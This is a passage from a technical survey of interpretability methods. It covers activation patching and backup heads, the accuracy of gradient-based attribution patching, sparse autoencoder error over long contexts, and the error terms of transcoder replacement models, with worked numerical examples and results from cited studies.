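A tester could rank components by restoration effects, which exclude INT. This helps with the four backup heads that resemble name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that these backups ranked 4th to 12th by restoration but 15th to 128th by removal. However, restoration misses heads that depend on other heads working. All nine heads that help detect the repeated name are in the top 26 by removal, but only one is in the top 26 by restoration.

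Testing components by both removal and restoration finds more of them than either method alone. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that removal can't recover a complete either-or structure and that restoration can't recover a complete both-needed one. But when the two structures occur together, a component can have no effect in either test. For example, a model might answer correctly with either C alone or A and B together. Removing A has no effect because C is enough, and restoring only A has no effect because B is missing. The same is true of B, so single-component patching finds only C, and only by restoration.

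Altered prompts that stay closer to the original reduce the interactions, but they can also remove the information the tester wants to trace. Swapping the two names in the indirect-object prompts brings the two rankings close together, but all four induction heads, which are among the nine heads that help detect the repeated name, fall out of the top 26. The induction head 5.5 ranks second when the altered prompt has three new names.

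Another approach is to remove a known part of the circuit first and then look for components whose effects grow. Gong and colleagues did this by removing the three name movers. Their method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. But the tester has to supply the right starting set, because the figure fell to about 40% when they started from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. The method also did less well outside this circuit, where its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.12 with a separate measure of repair.

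Removing components in groups that share a function can expose redundancy within a group, but it misses redundancy between groups. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examined ten heads in the indirect-object circuit and found the strongest redundancy between an induction head and a duplicate-token head, which have different functional labels.

A statistical model can include a term for every pair of components. For the SAE entries, this improved the ranking of held-out combinations in all 18 settings that Ma and colleagues tested. They then added as many as 16 fixed directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and measured its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam. Summing individual effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and including pairs reduced this to 39%. On the law questions alone, however, including pairs raised the unexplained share from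 77% to 93%. The statistical model has 137 coefficients to estimate for 16 components and would have 10,441 for GPT-2 small's 144 heads. It would still leave out interactions among three or more components.

According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, only a full combinatorial or recursive search is guaranteed to account for every interaction, and this is impractical for current language models. Measuring INT for one component takes much less computation. After the two ordinary runs, each component needs only two more, one to remove it and one to restore it. Repeating this at every level of load would show whether a component's score depends more on the rest of the network as load increases, but not which other components are responsible.

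## When gradient estimates of patching go wrong

Patching every connection separately requires one run of the network per connection, so most circuit searches use attribution patching, which estimates the scores from gradients. This method approximates the output as a linear function of each activation. If the true response is curved, the score can be wrong even for a single component patched on its own.

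### The straight-line estimate

Let a be a component's activation on the original prompt and a + δ its activation on the altered prompt. M is the output measure, such as the logit difference, as a function of this one activation. Taylor's theorem splits the true patching effect into three parts:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

The gradient ∇M and the matrix of second derivatives H are evaluated at a, and Φ contains the terms of third order and above. Attribution patching keeps only ∇M · δ. One forward pass on each prompt gives δ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. The error is the sum of the omitted terms, ½ δᵀHδ + Φ. Doubling δ doubles the estimate but quadruples the second-order term, so larger differences between the prompts tend to make the estimate less accurate.

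Suppose two components supply a and b, and the output is min(1, a + b). If a = b = 1, the sum is above the ceiling of 1, so a small change in either input has no effect and both gradients are 0. The estimated effect of removing both inputs is then 0, but removing them lowers the output from 1 to 0. At a = b = 0, both gradients are 1, so the estimated effect of restoring both inputs to 1 is 2, twice the true effect.

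Extra load can cause this error for a single component. On a light prompt with a = 0.9 and b = 0, the estimate for removing a is 0.9, which is correct. If filler text raises b to 0.2, the sum passes the ceiling and the estimate drops to 0. Removing a would still lower the output from 1 to 0.2, an effect of 0.8. A tester who relied on gradients would wrongly conclude that a no longer mattered.

### Early evidence and integrated gradients

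Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), the version for connections, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. They compared its estimates with real patching scores in a small model that completes Python docstrings and found an R² of only 0.27. From the best-fit line's slope of 0.531, they inferred that EAP estimates effects to be twice as large as they are. This inference is doubtful, because an R² of 0.27 would give a slope of about 0.52 even if both sets of scores had the same spread. Their tests of individual connections are better evidence of overestimation. When they gradually moved an activation towards its altered value, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial slope overstated the total change.

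On two of three tasks, EAP still recovered published circuits better than a slower search based on real patching, so a rough estimate can be good enough to rank connections. However, EAP can't work when the output measure is the distance from the model's original output probabilities. That distance is at its minimum in the original run, so every gradient is 0.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed flat gradients with EAP-IG, a method based on integrated gradients. It blends the input embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, computes the gradient for each blend, and averages the results. Five blends were enough in practice. In the example above, suppose a and b rise together from 0 to 1 in five equal steps. The gradient is 1 at the first two steps and 0 at the other three, so each component gets a score of 0.4. The total of 0.8 is close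 to the true joint effect of 1. But removing either component alone has no effect, so 0.4 overstates the patching score of each.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The difference was largest for subject-verb agreement, where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections. EAP had given too low a score to the connection from the input embeddings to the first MLP, which the task depends on. On indirect object identification, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on real patching exceeded 0.8.

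EAP-IG's estimation errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, but its scores correlated better with real patching scores, and it better identified the top 50 or so connections. Hanna and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG produces more faithful circuits because it scores the most important connections correctly. A faithful circuit is therefore weak evidence that the scores behind it are accurate. *EAP-GP* (2025) adds that the straight path between the two prompts can itself run through flat regions, and replaces it with one that adapts to the model to avoid them.

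### Adding the second-order term

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) add the term ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate. The full matrix H would be far too large to build, so they compute the gradient, multiply it by δ, and differentiate the result to get Hδ. Multiplying that by δ and halving it gives the correction. This takes two backward passes instead of one, and the time per prompt for Pythia-410M rose from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

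The same calculation gives a reliability score,

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M · δ|)

which compares the correction with the original estimate. A score near 0 means that the second-order term hardly matters, and a score near 1 means that it is about as large as the estimate itself.

If δ is large, a single correction can overshoot. The multi-step version divides δ into K equal parts and recalculates the gradient and correction at each step. In theory, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

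An output that levels off smoothly as an activation grows shows how these methods differ. Suppose the output is 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x is one component's activation, which is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. The table gives estimates of how much the output falls when x is removed and rises when x is restored.

| Method | Removing x | Restoring x |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.95 | 0.95 |
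| Gradient at the starting point | 0.15 | 3.00 |
| One second-order correction | 0.37 | −1.50 |
| Five corrected steps | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Gradient at the midpoint | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The reliability score is 1.5 in both directions, which correctly signals a problem. With a single correction, the estimate for restoring x even has the wrong sign. The last row uses gradients taken halfway between the two states, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) does in its analysis of patching. The second-order errors on either side of the midpoint cancel, but each component needs a separate run at its own midpoint.

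A hard ceiling is more difficult. In the example with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the second derivative at the starting point is also 0, so a single correction leaves the estimate at 0. Five steps give an estimate of 0.72, close to the true value of 0.8.

Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component. Correcting the estimates for MLP neurons with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, which is easy to calculate, gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature and almost unrelated to it.

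The tests covered attention heads, neurons and other components in models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column gives the error when integrated gradients are applied to each head separately, which is different from EAP-IG.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
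|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2 small, later years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too slow |

The correction works very well for indirect objects in GPT-2 and Llama but removes only a small part of the error on facts. In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. Both multi-step methods should become exact with enough steps, yet integrated gradients with 35 steps still had an error of about 18% for Pythia. Much of the remaining error may therefore come from something other than the curvature along the path.

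An error in the gradient estimate can rank a head too low to be included in a circuit. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, part of the published circuit for indirect objects, has a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Its gradient estimate is 0.174, which ranks it 27th, just outside a circuit of 26 heads. The correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 had already flagged it as a problem.

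The reliability score flags most bad estimates, but it also flags many good ones. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. For indirect objects in GPT-2, correcting only the components with scores of at least 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them, using 28% of the compute.

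### Correcting estimates with exact measurements

The same two researchers and a third colleague then tried to learn the estimates' errors from a few exact patches in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026). They start from a small example in GPT-2, where four components accounted for 80% of the total error on the test prompts and each component's error was similar from one prompt to the next. Patching those four exactly would therefore remove most of the error, but the tester first has to find them, and the components with the largest estimates don't always have the largest errors.

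Their method, Guided-AP, has one version for a single prompt. In their main experiments it uses 256 exact patches per layer:

1. Estimate every component's effect from one backward pass.
2. Sort the components by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch eight components from each group exactly.
3. Take the median error of these 64 estimates and add it to every estimate that has not been checked.
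4. Use the other 192 patches to replace the largest remaining estimates with exact values.

Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with using the same computing time to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates. On tasks involving indirect objects, facts and subject-verb agreement, Guided-AP lowered the average error for neurons by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B, and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B. It took one to two seconds per layer in Gemma, while patching every neuron took about one to two minutes.

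The sample has to represent ordinary components. Taking the median error from the components with the largest estimates and applying it to the rest made the results worse in eight of nine settings. The estimates were also already good before Guided-AP improved them. On a smaller set of Gemma prompts, the errors of plain attribution patching added up to only 1.4% to 1.8% of the total effect, and Guided-AP reduced this to between 0.7% and 1.2%.

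On the same prompts, second-order corrections to 256 selected neurons took about 19 seconds per layer and left more error. Zhang and Wang describe a much faster method for larger models, which computes the second-order terms of all components together, but each component's result then includes its interactions with all the others. For attention heads in Qwen3-8B, the combined size of these cross terms was typically 77 times that of a head's own second-order term.

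The other version of Guided-AP makes 1,600 exact patches spread over 50 prompts and records each attention head's average error. It then adds this error to the head's average estimate on later prompts, without patching them. On facts, this cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It used less compute than exact patching only for analyses of at least roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. On indirect objects in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%, probably because the 1,600 patches favored prompts on which a head's estimate was large.

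This second version is risky in a load test because it assumes that a component's error stays similar between prompts, which may not hold between a list of two names and a list of twenty. A tester would have to recalibrate at each level of load. The single-prompt version avoids this problem because it measures the errors on the prompt under study.

### What load could change

Attention weights can saturate. A head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The slope of a token's weight s with respect to its own score is s(1 − s), which is close to 0 when s is close to 1. Suppose the right name scores 5 points more than its only rival, so its weight is 0.993. If patching lowers its score by 10, the weight falls by 0.987, but the gradient estimate is a fall of only 0.066.

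Adding rivals can improve this estimate. With 19 equally weak rivals, the right name starts with a weight of 0.887, where the slope is much steeper. The gradient estimate of the fall in weight is then 1.01, and the true fall is 0.886.

Gradient estimates can also fail when the input repeats information. According to *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), the gradient for an attention score nearly vanishes when the tokens that share the attention have almost the same effect on the output. Lowering one token's score just moves attention to another token with nearly the same effect. A gradient-based search could therefore miss the attention to a relevant name if the filler repeats that name.

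Normalisation layers, which rescale a model's activations to a standard size, also make the response nonlinear. Suppose a component contributes 3 in one direction, the other components contribute 4 at right angles to it, and the layer divides by the total length of 5. The component contributes 0.6 to the output, which is the true effect of removing it. The gradient estimate is 0.38 because it extrapolates from the initial rate at which the rescaling changes. If extra features raise the other contribution from 4 to 12, the true effect is 0.243 and the estimate is 0.228. The estimate is closer because removing the component now changes the total length less.

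Replacing more names would probably make the altered prompt differ more from the original, and a larger difference is more likely to make the gradient estimate inaccurate. In Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 7.4% for attention heads when the altered prompt had one random token replaced, and 16.1% when the activations came from a different prompt. The error doesn't depend only on how far the activations move, though. They typically moved more than six times as far in Gemma as in GPT-2 small, where the median error was 5.1%.

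None of these studies measures the error against prompt length or the number of active features. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of neurons they scored, from 1,024 to 14,336, but not how much the prompt contained. A tester could measure the effect of load by running exact patching on a random sample of components at each load level and comparing the results with the gradient estimates. In the Gemma experiments, 32 or 64 components per layer were enough to estimate the typical error on a prompt.

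## Sparse autoencoder error as the context grows

Two teams that trained SAEs on a large scale in 2024 measured whether reconstruction error rises later in a text. Both found that it does, though not in every part of the network. The rise matters for a load test only if extra features cause it, since a long prompt can also be unusual in other ways.

### Error by token position

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs to reconstruct the residual stream of GPT-2 small and of models from the GPT-4 family. The residual stream is the running total to which every attention layer and MLP adds its output. It was harder to reconstruct at later tokens, and Gao and colleagues guessed that it holds more features there.

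Every passage was 64 tokens long, so unfamiliar length can't explain the rise in error. Each activation was also scaled to a norm of 1, so later activations weren't harder to reconstruct just because they had larger norms.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) released more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models and tracked their error over passages of 1,024 tokens. The error started close to zero and rose quickly over the first few tokens. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, it then kept rising but was almost flat after 100 tokens, and for those trained on the residual stream it levelled off more gradually. For those trained on MLP outputs, it peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly.

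The MLP error did not keep rising as the context grew, which suggests that extra tokens do not add features throughout the network. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention matters most when there is a lot of earlier text to draw on, while MLPs do much local work, such as recognising short sequences of words. On this view, a longer text adds load mainly where the network collects information from earlier tokens, so the number of tokens is a poor measure of the load on an MLP.

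The flat part of the attention curve doesn't rule out an effect of density, because features can stop being active as well as start. If each token adds three features and each feature stays active for 20 tokens, the number of active features reaches 60 at the twentieth token and stays there.

Unlike the curves of Gao and colleagues, these curves also rise if later activations are longer, because Lieberum and colleagues scaled all of an SAE's training activations by one fixed number. When an activation doubles in length and the SAE misses the same share of it, the squared error quadruples. It is also unclear how much the rise in error matters to the model. Replacing activations with SAE reconstructions made the model's predictions worse, but the measurements were too noisy to show a clear effect of position.

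### Why the first tokens mislead

At most layers of GPT-2 small, the first token's residual-stream activation is more than ten times as long as those of other tokens. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work that explains this activation as a resting place for attention. SAEs reconstruct it with very low relative error, but replacing it with the reconstruction harms the model's predictions much more than doing so at other positions.

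For example, suppose the activation extends 30 units along one fixed direction and 3 units at right angles to it. An SAE that reproduces only the fixed direction misses 9 of the 909 units of squared length, or about 1%, even though it loses everything else. Using the first token as the baseline therefore exaggerates how much worse the SAE gets as the context grows.

In SAEs for GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the two most frequently active dictionary entries always tracked position. One became more active later in the passage, and the other was more active early on, except at the first token. They suspect that the TopK limit kept both from being active even more often. In a circuit made of SAE entries, a longer prompt could therefore activate an entry unrelated to the prompt's content.

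### A fixed budget for a growing load

The assumption that Lubana and colleagues criticise, that every token needs about the same number of entries, comes from the training loss. The loss adds up a separate term for each token, made of the squared error and a penalty for using many entries. Minimising this sum is equivalent to finding the most probable coefficients under a Bayesian model in which the penalty plays the role of the prior. For a text of T tokens, the prior is

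P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

where z_t is the list of coefficients at token t, R is the penalty and λ is its strength. Because every factor has the same form, the prior gives the same distribution for the number of active entries at token 5 as at token 500, even though activations fill more dimensions by then.

A TopK SAE imposes the strictest version of this prior. Suppose it keeps k = 32 entries, all features are equally strong and at right angles, and each has its own dictionary entry. The SAE can fully reconstruct a token with 32 active features. With more, it drops the excess features and loses their share of the squared length, which is 20% for 40 active features, 50% for 64, and 75% for 128. The loss is smaller when the extra features are weak. If 32 of the 64 features are half as strong as the others, the SAE loses 8 of 40 units of squared length, or 20%.

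The argument is weaker for SAEs whose L0 can vary. Lieberum and colleagues used JumpReLU SAEs, in which each entry is active whenever it exceeds its own threshold. Their loss adds a fixed penalty for each active entry. Although the prior is the same at every position, a later token can use more entries as long as each one reduces the squared error by more than the penalty.

Such an SAE can still fail under load if more features share an activation of the same length. In an activation of length 1, 32 equal features would each have a strength of 0.18, and 64 would each have a strength of 0.125. An SAE with a threshold of 0.15 would therefore keep all the features in the first case and none in the second. Real features differ in strength, so the SAE would lose them more gradually as their number grew.

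Measurements on trained SAEs suggest that the budget accounts for only part of the average error. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 SAEs. For a dictionary of 131,072 entries, the formula gives an error of about 42% of the variance at k = 32 and 37% at k = 64. The same doubling of k would remove all the error in the example with 64 equal features.

In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) took BatchTopK SAEs that used about 20 entries per token on average and kept only the 20 largest on every token. The share of variance explained fell from 72.9% to 71.7% in Gemma-2-2B and from 93.1% to 92.9% in Pythia-160M. Tokens that had used more than 20 entries therefore gained little from the extra entries overall, although a few could have gained a lot.

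A tester can't fix a TopK SAE's error on long prompts by raising k. Gao and colleagues found that raising k slightly above its training value reduced the error, but raising it further made the error substantially worse. Adding a second loss term during training, computed with four times k entries, solved this but made the SAE slightly less accurate at k itself.

### When nearby activations use different entries

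Lubana and colleagues prove that an SAE that can use too few entries at a time switches entries between similar activations. The proof uses the fact that a fixed set of K entries can reproduce only activations in a flat region with at most K dimensions. If activations near some point vary in more than K directions, no single set can reproduce them all. For example, if they vary in two directions and the SAE can use only one entry at a time, each entry covers a single line, so the SAE needs different entries for neighbouring points. The proof extends this to activations on a smooth surface.

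It also assumes that the SAE keeps its error low. A real SAE may instead keep using the same entries and reconstruct less accurately, so a tester should check both which entries it uses and how large its error is. The proof concerns the number of directions in which activations vary near one point, so the rise in dimension across texts doesn't establish that the budget becomes too small within any one text.

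### What the error contains

In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the SAE error vector and more than 90% of its norm. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same contexts as smaller ones. A larger SAE may therefore lower the average error while still having the most error on the same prompts.

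The linear predictability of the SAE's error doesn't show whether a feature is missing from the dictionary or whether other features have crowded it out. If the dictionary lacks a feature, the error includes the part of the activation along that feature's direction, which is a linear function of the activation. But crowding also produces a partly predictable error. In the example with 64 equal features, if the SAE keeps a random 32, the best linear prediction of the error is half the activation, and it accounts for half of the error's squared length.

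Engels and colleagues found that the unpredictable part of the SAE error contained fewer features the SAE had yet to learn than the predictable part did, but still caused a proportional share of the damage to the model's predictions.

SAE coefficients also seem to capture lasting context less well than new information. Lubana and colleagues split the activations over a text into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part of equal energy. The coefficients of a TopK SAE had a similarity of 0.35 to the slow part and 0.54 to the fast part, on a scale from 0 to 1.

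In a related experiment, Gemma-2-2B received a 500-word random walk on a graph whose nodes were ordinary words. The graph's layout appeared in the model's activations, although the model could only have learned it from the prompt. The SAE coefficients reflected this layout only partly. A circuit made of SAE entries could likewise miss information that a model has built up over a long prompt, even if the average reconstruction error is low.

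### SAEs that use earlier tokens

Lubana and colleagues' Temporal Feature Analysis separates lasting context from new information. An attention layer predicts part of the current activation from earlier ones, and an ordinary sparse code describes the remainder. The limit on nonzero entries applies only to the remainder, so context that builds up over the text doesn't use up entries needed for new features.

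The change hardly affected average error. In Gemma-2-2B, the new method's normalised error on stories was 0.139, against 0.152 for a BatchTopK SAE. On web text both scored 0.139, and on code the new method was slightly worse, at 0.152 against 0.149. If accumulated context were overflowing the budget and causing most of the error, giving it a separate code with no limit on the number of entries should have helped much more. However, the attention layer may be a poor predictor, since it left an error of 0.34 to 0.38 on its own.

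Luo and colleagues instead give each SAE entry a memory. Let a_j(t) be the coefficient of entry j at token t. The decoder reads a running state,

h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t − 1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

where training chooses λ_j separately for each entry (this λ has nothing to do with the penalty strength above). An entry with λ_j close to 0 describes only the current token, and one with λ_j close to 1 changes slowly. The budget limits new coefficients to about 20 per token, but several hundred older ones can remain in the state.

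In Pythia-160M, the median learned λ_j was about 0.13, so a typical entry keeps only about an eighth of its state from one token to the next. Even a slow entry that Luo and colleagues describe in Gemma-2-2B, with λ_j = 0.918, loses half its state in about eight tokens. To carry information across hundreds of tokens, it would have to become active again along the way.

The table gives the percentage of variance each method explained when the decoder could use only the 20 most important entries for each token, and when it could use all of them. Temporal SAEs, an earlier design, train a fixed fifth of the entries to stay similar between neighbouring tokens.

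| Method | Pythia-160M, 20 entries | Pythia-160M, all | Gemma-2-2B, 20 entries | Gemma-2-2B, all | Entries in use per token, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 92.9 | 93.1 | 71.7 | 72.9 | 20 |
| Temporal SAE | 92.2 | 92.4 | 68.1 | 70.2 | 20 |
| Persistent SAE | 92.1 | 93.3 | 68.9 | 72.5 | 560 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 23.8 | 91.3 | 29.4 | 62.3 | 3,678 |

The Persistent SAE does about as well as the ordinary BatchTopK SAE, so its memory doesn't reduce the average error. Temporal Feature Analysis does much worse here than in the tests by Lubana and colleagues. It may have needed more training, because its attention layer has more than a billion parameters and Luo and colleagues trained it on about 500 million tokens, half as many as Lubana and colleagues used.

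All these scores are averages over tokens, so they don't show whether either method removes the rise in error with position. A method could do better on late tokens and slightly worse on early ones without changing its average.

A smaller experiment tested whether standard SAEs drop features that were active earlier. Luo and colleagues took the coefficients from one earlier token, gave each entry a fitted weight, and added the result to the current token's reconstruction. The previous token's coefficients removed 0.9% of a BatchTopK SAE's error in Pythia-160M and 0.4% in Gemma-2-2B. In Pythia-160M, coefficients from 32 tokens earlier removed 0.2%. Coefficients from unrelated text didn't help. Very little of the error therefore consists of features that the SAE detected at any one earlier token and then lost. But the test can't detect features that the SAE missed at both tokens, and it doesn't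 combine information from several earlier tokens.

### Fuller activations or unfamiliar text

A long prompt may also contain text unlike the SAE's training data. When Lieberum and colleagues inserted their SAEs into the model, the SAEs did the least damage on mathematics problems and the most on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. They suspect the SAEs did poorly on the proceedings because their training text was mostly English. Filler in an unusual style or language could likewise raise the error without activating more features.

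The context may also be longer than any the SAE was trained on. Luo and colleagues trained Persistent SAEs on passages of 32 to 512 tokens and found that the median λ_j rose only from 0.122 to 0.151 as the passages got longer. The memories that entries learn therefore depend little on training length, but this doesn't show how well an SAE reconstructs activations beyond that length.

Luo and colleagues' test on AI agents comes closer to this situation. They trained classifiers on SAE coefficients to detect a malicious instruction planted in material the agent read. They trained each classifier at the end of that material and applied it up to 350 tokens later. With standard SAEs, accuracy fell towards chance, while the slow entries of a Persistent SAE kept more of the signal. But the SAEs were trained on general text and tested on transcripts of agents using tools, so the fall could reflect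 the unfamiliar format, the distance from the instruction or the number of competing features. The signal may also have moved to other entries that the classifier didn't use.

One way to separate density from length is to use the shuffled passages that Luo and colleagues created for another purpose. They joined sentences from different documents, which keeps each sentence intact but removes any lasting topic. In ordinary documents, the signal along an SAE entry's direction was still above its usual level 512 tokens after the entry had been active, but in the shuffled passages it faded to about zero well before that. In their fitted curves, the signal after 64 tokens was about 26% of its one-token level for ordinary text and about 2% for shuffled text.

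A tester could measure reconstruction error by position in both the ordinary and the shuffled passages. A steeper rise in the ordinary passages would suggest that lasting features add to the load. A similar rise in both would suggest that the cause is something else that changes with position, such as the length of the activation vectors. Shuffling makes the text less natural, so the tester should compare how the error changes with position rather than its overall level.

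A tester could check whether unfamiliar length makes the error grow by training one SAE on short passages and another on long ones, using the same number of tokens, and comparing their errors at the same positions in new text. If both get worse at the same rate, the later activations are probably harder to reconstruct. If the SAE trained on short passages does worse than the other only beyond its training length, unfamiliar length is the more likely cause.

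## Transcoder error across layers and long prompts

An SAE's error leaves a gap in the description of one layer's activations. When transcoders replace many layers, an error at one layer can also change the input to the next. A mechanism traced through transcoders may therefore lack a step, or contain a step with no traceable cause.

### Building a local replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build a separate replacement model for each prompt, which they call a local replacement model. They applied the method to a small 18-layer language model and to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It works in four steps:

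1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record every MLP's output at every token, all the attention weights, and the numbers that the normalisation layers divide by.
2. Replace the MLPs with transcoders.
3. Fix the attention weights and the normalisation numbers at their recorded values.
4. At each layer and token, subtract the transcoders' prediction from the recorded MLP output, and add the difference back as a constant called the error term.

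After these steps, the input to each transcoder entry is a sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens, earlier entries and error terms. In an attribution graph, each contribution is an arrow. Error terms have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so a researcher tracing a computation backwards has to stop at an error term.

### A match that holds by construction

If m is the MLP's real output and m̂ is the transcoder's prediction, the local replacement model uses m̂ + (m − m̂), which equals m, so the model's output matches the original's exactly, however bad the prediction is. Even transcoders that always predicted zero would give a perfect match, because the error terms would supply the entire MLP output.

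The match holds only for that prompt, and only until a researcher changes something inside the model. Suppose an MLP doubles its input, while its transcoder multiplies it by 1.5. For an input of 4, the outputs are 8 and 6, so the error term is 2. If the researcher lowers the input to 2, the MLP gives 4, but the error term stays at 2, so the local replacement model gives 3 + 2 = 5.

Ameisen and colleagues measured this kind of mismatch by making the same change in both models. One layer later, the resulting changes in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably over further layers. The direction of the change became less accurate gradually, but its size could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. They suspect the fixed normalisation causes the errors in size.

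Individual arrows in the graph did better. On 20 prompts, one entry's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first entry from the original model. These tests also kept the attention weights fixed.

### Running without the error terms

A stricter test removes the error terms and lets attention respond normally. Each transcoder then receives activations that earlier transcoders have distorted, although it was trained only on activations from the original model.

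Suppose each transcoder adds an error of 0.1, and each layer enlarges the error it receives by 20%. The total is 0.1 after one layer, 0.74 after five and 2.6 after ten. If each layer instead shrinks the incoming error by 20%, the total is 0.45 after ten layers. Testing each transcoder separately on the original activations would show an error of 0.1 at every layer in both cases.

For the 18-layer model, the largest set of transcoders had 10 million entries, with an average of 88 active per token. Its average reconstruction error was about 11.5%. Without error terms, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reconstruction error was 21.7%, with 235 active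 entries per token.

### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of an attribution graph depends on error terms. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from tokens and transcoder entries instead of error terms, with more weight on nodes that affect the output more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that a researcher can trace back to the prompt's tokens.

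The table gives both scores for one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model continues with "telephone". A per-layer transcoder predicts only its own layer's MLP output. In a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen and colleagues prefer, an entry can also contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers.

| Transcoder type | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
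| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The replacement scores differ much more than the completeness scores because the replacement score falls with every step in a path. If each node gets 20% of its input from error terms, completeness is 0.8 for a path of any length. The replacement score, which is the share traceable to the tokens, is 0.8² = 0.64 after two steps, 0.41 after four and 0.26 after six.

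On another prompt, about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Combining these lengths with the completeness scores in the table gives replacement scores of about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the measured values. This is only a rough check because the path lengths and scores come from different prompts, but it suggests that shorter paths account for most of the cross-layer advantage.

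A shorter path is an improvement only if it matches how the model computes. On the capital-city prompt, the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path through Copenhagen entries, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to entries at layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues note that the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark entries reinforcing each other. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph hides part of the mechanism.

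If a heavier prompt takes a path of six steps instead of four, the replacement score in the example falls from 0.41 to 0.26, even though every transcoder is as accurate as before. A load tester should therefore report completeness and path length alongside the replacement score.

A specific claim about a mechanism can be true even when the score is low. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an" because the word after it is "accountant". Transcoder entries for the planned word carried only a modest share of the total influence on the output. But setting them to zero in the Qwen3 models made "an" less likely, which is direct evidence that they matter.

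### Reconstruction of layers and behaviour of the whole model

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, distinguish reconstruction from replacement. Reconstruction is how closely a substitute matches each MLP's output. They measure it by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 0 for a perfect match. Replacement is how closely the whole model behaves like the original once the substitutes are in place. One measure of it is top-1 agreement, the share of cases in which both models have the same most likely next token. Another is the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities,

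KL = Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the original model's probability for a token and q is the replacement model's. The two measures can disagree. Suppose the original model gives "Ann" 60% and "Pete" 40%.

| Replacement model | KL divergence | Same top token |
|---|---|---|
| Ann 51%, Pete 49% | 0.02 | Yes |
| Ann 49%, Pete 51% | 0.02 | No |
| Ann 99%, Pete 1% | 1.18 | Yes |

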